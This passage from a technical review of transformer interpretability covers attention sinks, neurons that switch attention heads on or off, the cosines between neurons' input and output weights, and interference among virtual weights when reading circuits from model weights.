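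Some of the same dimensions also stand out in the weights of the attention heads. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each attention matrix reads from or writes to each dimension of the residual stream. They counted a dimension as an outlier in a matrix if the norm of its weights was more than four standard deviations above the average. In LLaMA2-7B, dimension 2533 is an outlier in the query matrices of all 32 layers, the key matrices of 12, the output matrices of 13 and the value matrix of one.

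This is roughly what one would expect of a dimension that determines where heads attend but supplies little information. But the match with the massive activations is only partial. Dewage and colleagues list three leading dimensions for the model, and 1415 isn't among them. Sun, Chen and colleagues didn't find massive activations in two of the three, 3431 and 1512. The analysis also uses the stored attention matrices, so a small RMSNorm multiplier could offset a large norm.

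In LLaMA-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues set unusually large entries in the attention matrices to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell by 21.8 percentage points when they removed 234,239 entries from the key matrices, by 17.2 points when they removed 883,337 from the query matrices, and by 4.8 points when they removed 98,866 from the value matrices. Large key weights therefore seem especially important, but because the experiment removed them in all dimensions at once, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from disrupting sinks.

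### Scoring neurons against the BOS key

Because GPT-2's BOS key is constant, Gurnee and colleagues can give each pair of a neuron and a head a single score,

$$h = w_{\text{out}}^\top W_Q^\top k_{\text{BOS}}$$

with the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1. If $h$ is positive, a positive activation turns the head's query towards the BOS key and makes the head less active. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron an attention deactivation neuron. An attention activation neuron has a negative score, so its firing moves attention away from BOS and makes the head write more.

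The score leaves out how large the neuron's output is. With an activation of $a$ and a LayerNorm divisor of $s$, the neuron changes the BOS attention score by

$$\delta = \frac{a\,\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert\,h}{s\,\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Heads in GPT-2 medium have $d_h = 64$, so $\sqrt{d_h}$ is 8. If $h$ is 3, the output norm is 2, the activation is 4 and $s$ is 1, the BOS score rises by 3.

Suppose a head can attend only to BOS and one content token, and the two have equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising the BOS score by 3 reduces the content token's weight to $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 0.05. If the BOS output is 19.4 times shorter than the content output and at right angles to it, this change makes the head's total output about seven times shorter.

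The effect depends strongly on where the head was attending before:

| Content weight before | Content weight after raising the BOS score by 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 |

A head that is strongly focused on a content token mostly stays on, and a head that is already inactive changes little. The same neuron can therefore switch a head off in one context and have almost no effect in another.

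Gurnee and colleagues compared the scores of all neuron-head pairs with those of random directions of length 1. For a given head, random scores average zero and have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\lVert W_Q^\top k_{\text{BOS}} \rVert}{\sqrt{1024}}$$

GPT-2 medium has about 18 million pairs of a neuron and a head in a later layer. Among that many pairs, chance alone would produce a few scores more than five standard deviations from zero. A top-ranked neuron should therefore score well beyond that and stand out from other neurons in its layer.

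The score also doesn't include the neuron's effect on tokens other than BOS, even though attention weights depend on the differences between tokens' attention scores. If a neuron raises the attention scores of BOS and every other token by 3, the weights don't change. Subtracting the neuron's average effect on the other keys would correct for this, but those keys vary with the text, so one has to run the model to find out whether a high-scoring neuron affects the head.

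### Testing the connection

Gurnee and colleagues did this with path ablation. They took neuron 4.3594, which has the highest score in its layer for head 5.0, and removed its output from that head's input only. They tested randomly selected tokens from the second half of the context, because heads have few tokens to attend to near the start of a text.

When the neuron's activation was positive, removing its contribution lowered the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output. The neuron therefore suppresses this head on ordinary text at its natural activations.

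They give five more examples of neurons that activate or deactivate a head:

| Head | Neurons tested |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.3594 |
| 15.8 | 14.411, 14.1625 and 14.2335 |
| 20.4 | 19.2509 |
| 22.7 | 20.2114 |

This makes six pairs, involving four of the model's 384 heads. In five of them, the neuron is in the layer just before the head, and in the sixth it is two layers before. All six come from one trained model, so they don't show whether other seeds produce a neuron for the same kind of head. We also can't tell from them how common such neurons are or whether they usually act on heads in nearby layers.

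The experiment also doesn't show whether these connections affect the model's predictions, because Gurnee and colleagues measured only attention to BOS and the norm of the head's output. A head could write much less without changing the next-token prediction, especially if other heads do similar work. Testing this would also require measuring how much the loss changes when the connections are removed.

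It would also help to know when the neurons fire. For example, if head 15.8 copied names, we would expect its deactivation neurons to fire where a name is unlikely to come next. A neuron that fires on almost every token would act more like a constant bias than a switch.

### Do heads really use sinks to rest?

If sinks exist so that heads can switch off, then deactivation neurons control a function the model needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues instead describe sinks as a way to add a constant to a head's output. In LLaMA2-7B, the part of the output that comes from sink tokens is nearly the same at every position. They also trained a small GPT-2 in which each head had an extra learned key and value to attend to. It performed as well as the standard model but had no massive activations.

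The extra key and value supply a constant vector, but they also give the head somewhere to rest. An and colleagues separated these two functions by training small GPT-2 models with five kinds of attention:

| Attention | What it adds | Do outliers appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | yes |
| Fixed bias | a constant vector | yes |
| Context-dependent bias | a vector whose weight varies, while the weights on real tokens still sum to one | yes |
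| Extra key and value | an extra item that competes with real tokens for attention | no |
| Scaling factor | a number, computed from the input, that multiplies the head's output | no |

The outliers disappeared only when the head had another way to reduce how much it takes from real tokens. Adding a constant wasn't enough, even when the constant's weight could vary. This is good evidence for the resting account, although the models were small and each was trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

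Another theory in the survey by Su and colleagues is that sinks prevent too much mixing. Each attention layer combines information from different tokens, so after many layers the tokens' vectors could become almost the same. Attention to BOS slows this. They cite supporting work in which changing one token affected the others less when the text began with a sink. *What Layers When* (2025) similarly suggests that models use BOS to "dilute" attention.

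This theory is compatible with the idea of resting, since a resting head doesn't mix anything, but it gives a different reason why the head rests. If each head rests when its own task doesn't come up, different heads should have different deactivation neurons that fire in different contexts. If heads rest because the model as a whole needs less mixing, some neurons should quiet many heads at once. The six tested pairs are too few to distinguish these possibilities, and path ablation into a single head wouldn't show a neuron's effect on the others.

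Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that sinks and large values in fixed dimensions both work with normalisation to rescale everything else. For attention, this is close to the resting account, because a high BOS score enlarges softmax's denominator and shrinks every other weight. Another theory is that sink tokens are fixed reference points around which the model arranges its other representations. Su and colleagues note that the evidence for this theory is mostly correlational.

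Experiments on trained models also suggest that sinks are useful. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing them completely made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. But removing sinks could harm the performance of a model that learned to rely on them, even if a model with a different design would never have needed them.

### Models with fewer sinks

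Training models with different designs gets around this problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each, and varied the normalisation. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are among the model's heads:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
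| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function on each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

These changes removed most or nearly all of the massive activations' size but left many sinks. The chain in LLaMA2-7B is therefore only one way to make a sink. The models in the table perform about equally well, so massive activations don't seem necessary for good predictions either.

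Other designs reduce the sinks themselves. Softmax-1, one of the alternatives in the survey, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$A_s = \frac{e^{x_s}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_s$ is the attention score of source $s$. If all scores are very negative, all the weights approach zero, so the head doesn't need a sink. Su and colleagues report that this change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Another replacement for softmax, Softpick, eliminated sinks in models with 340 million parameters.

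Gated attention keeps softmax but multiplies the head's output by a number computed from the current residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that separate gates for each head, or for each channel within a head, eliminated sinks with little effect on perplexity. A single gate shared by all heads at a token didn't work as well. Strong sinks also remained when the gates didn't use the context, or depended only on the position or the token's embedding. These results favour the view that different heads need to be switched off at different tokens. They are harder to explain if sinks mainly reduce mixing across the whole model, because a shared gate should do that too.

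### What would happen to deactivation neurons?

The resting account can be tested in gated models. Suppose a head's gate is $g = \text{sigmoid}(w_g \cdot x)$, a number between 0 and 1. A neuron can close the gate without using the BOS key, by writing a vector with a strongly negative dot product with $w_g$. If the account is right, scores against the BOS key should fall to the range of random directions or ordinary neurons. If dedicated switch neurons are still useful, new outliers should appear in $w_g \cdot w_{\text{out}}$.

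New outliers might also fail to appear, because the gate reads the residual stream and applies a nonlinearity, much as a neuron does, so it could learn to detect the right contexts without their help. Their absence would therefore not count against the resting account. It would count against the account if many neurons had extreme scores against a BOS key that heads no longer attend to.

With Softmax-1, a neuron could switch a head off by turning the head's query away from the keys of all ordinary tokens, so one would have to look for a different pattern in the weights. If there is one content token with a score of 0, its attention weight is 0.5, and lowering the score by 3 reduces that to 0.05, just as raising the BOS score did. In a model with an extra learned key, the original formula still works if that key replaces $k_{\text{BOS}}$.

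A single score can also stop being meaningful if BOS carries information about the prompt. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a method that makes the BOS representation depend on the prompt. The BOS key then varies from prompt to prompt, so a neuron would have a distribution of scores for each head instead of one fixed number. With this method, later layers also attended less to BOS and more to the prompt's other tokens in all five settings tested.

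A better test of these predictions than deleting BOS from GPT-2's input would be to train models with and without gates from several seeds and compare their neurons' scores. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared sinks, activation sizes and perplexity, but not the weight composition between individual neurons and attention heads. Deleting BOS would be a poor test because another token would become the first and could become the sink.

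## What do input weights show about what a neuron reads and rewrites?

A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and so when it can switch off a head or flatten a prediction. Kearney (2023), in the MIT thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, tested how much information these weights pick out in GPT-2. For each of 12 simple properties of a token, such as whether it repeats an earlier one, Kearney looked for the single direction whose dot product with the stream best identified tokens with that property. In layer 5, the best input weights recognised repeated tokens with 94% accuracy, compared with 87% for the best output weights and 62% for the best coordinate of the stream. The search had four times as many neurons as coordinates to choose from, but that can't explain why input weights beat output weights.

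### The cosine between input and output weights

The input and output weights of a neuron are both directions in the residual stream, so one can compare them with each other. Leaving out LayerNorm and the bias, a neuron reads $z = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ and adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$, where $a = \sigma(z)$. Afterwards, the dot product of the stream with the input weights is

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot (x + a\,w_{\text{out}}) = z + a\,\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$$

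Suppose both vectors have length 1 and $z$ is 2, so a GELU neuron has an activation of about 1.95. With a cosine of +1, the neuron strengthens the direction it detected from 2 to 3.95. With a cosine of −1, it removes almost all of that direction, leaving 0.05. With a cosine of 0, the value stays at 2 and the neuron writes in an orthogonal direction.

The cosine doesn't determine how much of the signal the neuron removes. If the output weights were half as long, the neuron would remove only about half of the signal, even with a cosine of −1. The neuron also leaves strongly negative values of $z$ almost unchanged, because GELU is close to zero there.

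Gurnee and colleagues compared the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights with how often the neuron fires (has a positive activation) in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. Almost all neurons that fire very often have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and few have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds. The cosines also seem to stay between about −0.8 and +0.8. Gurnee and colleagues list this range and the link between frequent firing and opposing weights among the "mysteries" they don't fully understand.

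A neuron that is nearly always on hardly uses its nonlinearity. If its input and output weights also point in nearly opposite directions, it subtracts a roughly fixed fraction of one direction at every token. This doesn't explain why training produces such neurons. The apparent bound on the cosine means that even the most extreme of them do more than erase the direction they read. At a cosine of −0.8, the part of the output vector at right angles to the input weights is 0.6 times as long as the whole vector.

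### Erasure and preserve neurons

Kearney found the same kind of neuron while looking for connections between layers. The thesis compares every neuron's output weights with every neuron's input weights in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, a larger open model. In most layers, the output weights best matched input weights in the same layer, often those of the same neuron. Kearney had expected them to best match input weights in the next few layers.

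Such a match can't be a connection within the layer, because all of the layer's neurons read the stream before any of them writes to it. Kearney proposes that the stream has limited room, so the model has to delete information that is no longer needed. Erasure neurons would delete it, while preserve neurons, which have a positive cosine, would strengthen a direction that other neurons' outputs might otherwise obscure.

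To test this, Kearney ran GPT-2 on ordinary English text and examined a few neurons of each kind from layer 1. Adding an erasure neuron's output reduced the spread of values along its input direction and moved them closer to zero. Removing the neuron made the MLP's output along that direction follow the original value much more closely. Preserve neurons had the opposite effect. Without them, the correlation between the original value and the output disappeared or became negative.

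Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since removing a term that falls as the input rises always makes the remaining sum rise more with the input. The size of the change is informative, because removing one neuron among thousands could easily have made no visible difference. However, Kearney chose the neurons by their weights and didn't compare them with random ones. Kearney also measured only the MLP's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether later layers need the erased space or whether predictions get worse without these neurons.

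### Six classes of gated neurons

A gated neuron has three weight vectors and therefore three cosines. Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons into six classes using two of them, with a cutoff of 0.5. They ignore the sign of the cosine between gate and output weights, since the sign of a gated neuron's output vector is arbitrary on its own. The third cosine, between the gate and linear input weights, only separates typical from atypical members of a class, which the table combines:

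| Class | $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ | $\lvert\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})\rvert$ | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
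| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

In a conditional enrichment neuron, the gate weights might detect that a verb is likely to come next, while the linear input and output weights both represent "review". If a verb is likely, the neuron amplifies any evidence for or against "review" already in the residual stream. A conditional depletion neuron would shrink that evidence. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and output weights could represent "review" and the linear input weights "verb expected". When "review" is present, the neuron then strengthens it if a verb is likely and weakens it if not.

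Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median cosine between linear input and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7–11, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons.

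They summarise this as enrichment in the early-middle layers and a tendency towards depletion later. Nearly all of the enrichment is conditional, as the table shows for OLMo-7B. The later shift is also milder than this summary suggests, because the median can be slightly below zero without many neurons falling below −0.5. In the last layers of Llama-3.2-3B, relatively few neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class.

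That class is less orthogonal than its name suggests. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 still counts as orthogonal, although random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted the cosines, many neurons in this class belonged to clusters centred above or below zero.

Most neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and linear input weight vectors, but both vectors can respond to the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. A neuron with these two input vectors is more selective than one whose input vectors are both (1, 0), because a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive instead of just the first. One neuron in OLMo-7B has a cosine of −0.03 between its input vectors, and both vectors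 respond to words like "here". The neuron promotes "there", most strongly after "here or".

The results differ from those for GPT-2, where neurons with strongly negative input-output cosines are mostly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models are organised differently. But the link with firing frequency carries over. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report in *GLUScope* that OLMo-7B neurons with more negative cosines have positive gate inputs more often.

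### A depletion neuron that sometimes promotes its word

Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, shows that a neuron's class can be misleading. Its output weights closely match the unembedding row for "again", and both of its input vectors point away from that row. The cosine between its linear input and output weights is −0.85, which puts it clearly in the depletion class.

Its two input vectors have a cosine of 0.72 with each other. If the stream pointed in all directions equally often, their dot products with it would have the same sign on about 75% of tokens. But when Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on 20 million tokens of its training data, a single combination with opposite signs accounted for 67.7%:

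| Gate input | Linear input | Effect on "again" | Where the strongest examples occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | lowers it | before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | negative | raises it | where "again" is plausible, as after "once" |
| positive | positive | raises it | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | lowers it | no clear pattern |

In the most common case, the neuron may stop the model from predicting "again" where a similar adverb fits better. The second row, which covers 17% of tokens, is more surprising because the neuron reinforces "again" when the stream already favours it, although the neuron's weights suggest it should do the opposite.

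This happens because Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a negative gate input and a negative linear input give a positive activation. Swish never falls below about −0.28, which keeps these activations small. The largest is 1.58, which requires a linear input of −5.7 or lower. The neuron's activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, so someone who looked only at the strongest ones would miss these examples.

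Gerstner and Schütze picked their example neurons because they expected them to be interpretable, and all six main examples come from the last few layers. This example still shows that a neuron's weight-based class doesn't determine what it does on a given text.

### What the classes predict

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons help with factual recall. When a model reads "Ireland", its early layers add related information, such as "Dublin", which later layers can use. A neuron whose output resembles its input without matching it exactly could add this information. They tentatively suggest that depletion neurons remove information that the final prediction doesn't need.

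Both proposals can be tested by ablation. Removing conditional enrichment neurons at the word "Ireland" should make the model worse at answering questions about the country, and should do more damage than removing other neurons of similar norm from the same layers. Removing late depletion neurons should leave more irrelevant information in the stream and make the final prediction worse. The 2025 paper left such experiments to future work. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) cites a follow-up by Gerstner and three colleagues, *Weakening neurons* (2026), whose subtitle refers to the "outsize influence" of such neurons.

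The classes also overlap with the outliers that researchers find from output weights alone, though nobody has yet explained why. OLMo-7B has only two neurons that meet Gerstner and Schütze's criterion for entropy neurons, and both are conditional depletion neurons. Of the 21 neurons whose output weights most closely match some head's query for the BOS token, 17 are depletion neurons, a class that makes up 0.24% of the model's neurons.

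### From attention heads to neurons

Neurons also read what attention heads write. In the first layer, this connection is simple enough to calculate for every token in the vocabulary, because the information a head takes from a token depends only on that token and its position. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) does this for GPT-2 Small.

The obstacle is softmax, which makes each token's attention weight depend on all the other tokens. Gibson first splits the attention score into a part for the source's position and a part for its content. Softmax exponentiates the score, so the two parts multiply:

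$$A_i \approx \frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_k p_k\,c(x_k)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attention that position $i$ would get if all tokens were identical, and $c(x_i)$ measures how strongly the head favours the token $x_i$. LayerNorm mixes position and content slightly, so the split is inexact and typically assigns about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

The denominator $D$ is a weighted average of $c$ over the text, and an average over many tokens varies little. If tokens were independent draws, the variance of $D$ would be about $\text{Var}(c)\sum_i p_i^2$. Its standard deviation would then be 4.5% of a single token's for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens, and 45% for one that spreads it evenly over five.

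Gibson found six of the layer's 12 heads with broad attention and fairly stable denominators. One can therefore measure each head's $D$ on a single "calibration text" and treat it as a constant for all other texts. These heads also spread their attention over position in similar ways, so Gibson uses the same $p_i$ for all of them. Their combined contribution to the input of neuron $j$ is then

$$\sum_i p_i\,g_j(x_i), \qquad g_j(t) = \sum_h \frac{c_h(t)\; w_{\text{in}}^{j} \cdot W_{OV}^{h}\,e_t}{s\,D_h}$$

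where $e_t$ is the normalised embedding of token $t$ and $s$ is the divisor of the LayerNorm before the MLP. Each vocabulary token has a fixed score $g_j(t)$ for each neuron, and the heads add up the scores of the preceding text, giving nearby tokens somewhat more weight. In other words, they compute a linear summary of the text.

To find neurons that depend on this summary, Gibson looked for those with large scores for at least 20 tokens, and reports finding hundreds. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "centre", "behaviour" and "NHS", and its lowest-scoring include "favor", "center", "mom" and "gotten". It didn't fire on the calibration text, so Gibson found it without seeing any text that activates it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion, police reports or computer code.

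Gibson then checked the approximation on 1,000 web texts. At each position, Gibson replaced the current token with "the", ran the model and measured what the six heads contributed to each selected neuron's input. The measured and predicted contributions had a median correlation of 0.95, and the predictions left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.95 alone would leave only about 10% unexplained, so the approximation probably also gets the size or average level of the contributions slightly wrong.

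The method does worst on texts with an unusual number of very common words such as "the", because some of the six heads favour these words, which changes those heads' denominators. For example, it consistently underestimates how much the Bible contributes to a neuron for religious text. A calibration text of the same kind should reduce such errors. Extending the method to later layers or to models with rotary position embeddings would be harder.

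The check covers the input from six heads, but a neuron also receives the current token's embedding and the output of the other six heads. Gibson didn't ablate any neurons, so it is unknown whether GPT-2 Small uses neuron 704 to choose between "colour" and "color". One could test this by ablating the neuron while running the model on British texts and comparing the probabilities of the two spellings.

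*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar experiment on connections in the opposite direction, from neurons to heads. It ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights connect to five induction heads. Mean-ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5% of the model's improvement on repeated text, compared with 0.1% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The most strongly connected neurons therefore matter as a group, but ablating only the top 100 removed less than 1% of the improvement, so this connection isn't a minimal circuit.

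## Can a circuit be read from the weights alone?

A circuit read from a model's weights would describe what the model does on any text. Reading one this way is hard because units overlap in the narrow residual stream they share, so two units that never affect each other on real text can still have a large virtual weight between them.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in small artificial networks that compress a list of features and then try to recover it:

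$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French". ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The product $W^\top W$ contains the virtual weights from each original feature to each recovered one. Ideally, the weight from each feature to itself would be 1 and all other weights would be 0, but that is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

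Five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. If only one feature is active at a time, ReLU removes the effect of the −0.81 weights, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the 0.31 weights. The network recovers the right feature, though at 0.69 instead of 1. But a list of its largest connections by magnitude would include ten weights of −0.81 between unrelated features, which are almost as large as the weights of 1 from each feature to itself.

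These are interference weights. Olah and colleagues consider several definitions. One is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal weights, but nobody knows the ideal weights for a real model. Under another, a virtual weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss, which researchers can measure.

In one of the toy models, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. But when Olah and colleagues trained pairs of simpler models from different seeds, the real weights matched much better between the two models in each pair than the interference weights did. A connection that recurs across seeds is therefore less likely to be interference.

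### A small model written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained transformer. Their model, built at Anthropic, has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 1,024 neurons, and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no LayerNorm, so the weight products don't have to account for a divisor that changes with the input.

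They describe the MLP with a transcoder rather than its neurons, because neurons tend to be polysemantic. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. This one has 4,096 units, which they call features. They add the transcoder's remaining error back in, so the expanded model makes the same predictions as the original.

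The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and a text can have 1,024 positions, which gives 5,120 possible inputs. Multiplying out every path produces about 331 million virtual weights from only 2.9 million parameters:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit, through a head | 83.9 million |
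| Input to feature, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting a head's attention | 104.9 million |

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output distribution, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[a^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

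where $a$ is the activation of the unit at the other end, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$, and the average is over the training text. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight.

If $a$ is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is 10,000 times as much. A large weight therefore has little effect if its token is never plausible when the unit is active.

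Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next, it is

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1-e^{-aw})\right) + a\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if token $j$ comes next and 0 otherwise. If token $j$ never follows, the second term is always zero. For a positive weight and activation the first term is negative, so the weight can only do harm.

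Turner and colleagues studied how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", a word from a capitalised paper title. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

The weight does little damage because other paths lower the logit of "utions". Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible capitalised endings. This example involves only the embedding and the unembedding, so it doesn't depend on the transcoder.

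### Helpful and harmful weights of every size

Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude. Effectiveness separates them better, but only among the most effective weights. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.

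Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Share removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 3.38, so most virtual weights barely affect its predictions. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage. But even with 85% of the virtual weights removed, the expanded model has 17 times as many weights as the original has parameters. Cutting it to about the original's parameter count seriously harmed the predictions.

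Better scores probably wouldn't help much, because so many of the weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. That figure alone is weak evidence, since 12.7% of the sample had no effect at all and about half of the rest would come out positive by chance. But Turner and colleagues report that tens of percent of weights have helpfulness clearly above zero, which amounts to tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model.

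The benefit is very uneven, however. They estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of removing many together.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of units. For example, if many tokens behave alike because they end words, one connection from "ends a word" could replace thousands of connections from single tokens. The transcoder may also be a weakness, because it can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the layer it replaces, as Olah (2025) warns in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The model was also still improving when training stopped, so a fully trained one might have a different share of interference.

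### When the largest weights are the right ones

Large virtual weights are often informative. One transcoder feature in the same model responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights lower tokens such as " European". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness hardly changes the list. However, another feature, for the ends of French and other European words, has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these weights are ineffective or harmful.

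A third feature fires on line breaks in blocks of code declarations. The attention heads detect that the text is code, and strongly negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens stop the feature from firing on those. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from token positions, but position has little influence on when it fires because the heads supply a position signal that almost exactly cancels the direct one. Reading only the direct weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

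### Global weights in larger models

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues reported earlier evidence of interference. They trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, and calculated the virtual weights (which they call global weights) between features in different layers.

The appendix of *Circuit Tracing* reports a test that sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens to see which connected pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Turner and colleagues attribute this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix describes it as evidence about the 18-layer model. The finding is only suggestive, because the pairs could be active together on rarer text. Large negative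 weights are even harder to judge, since a feature that strongly suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time.

One remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5.

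Another remedy is to multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. But some tiny virtual weights moved to the top of the list, so much of the ranking came from the activation statistics. Both remedies require running the model on text, as do effectiveness and helpfulness. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference was a main reason for tracing circuits on single prompts instead.

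### What this means for outlier neurons

An outlier neuron's connection could also be interference, so a claim about what it does needs support from an intervention:

| Claim based on weights | Intervention |
|---|---|
| Entropy neurons change confidence through LayerNorm | Freezing the divisor removes most of their effect in several models |
| Six neurons in GPT-2 medium turn attention heads up or down | Path ablation changes the heads' activity, but nobody measured the effect on predictions |
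| Head 8.3 in GPT-2 Small strongly affects head 9.9 | Steering raised attention only from 9% to 12% |
| Thousands of neurons promote or suppress sets of tokens | None for most individual neurons |

The evidence for the last claim goes beyond the size of single weights. In the one-layer model, the virtual weights from "IN" to the logits were roughly normally distributed. Interference of that kind wouldn't give a neuron high vocabulary kurtosis, and it would be very unlikely to raise the logits of all the years from 1700 to 2050 and little else. The same types of neuron also appear in models trained from different seeds. The pattern in the weights is therefore probably real.

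Effectiveness offers a cheap first check of whether a particular neuron in the last layer matters on real text. With $z = W_U w_{\text{out}}$ and a LayerNorm divisor of $s$, a neuron's effectiveness is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a^2}{s^2}\,\text{Var}_p(z)\right]$$

where $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance under the model's own probabilities. Suppression neurons should do well on this measure, because they tend to fire where the tokens they suppress are plausible. Entropy neurons would score close to zero, because the formula leaves out their effect on $s$. A low score would therefore not be enough to dismiss a neuron.

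### Training models to have readable weights

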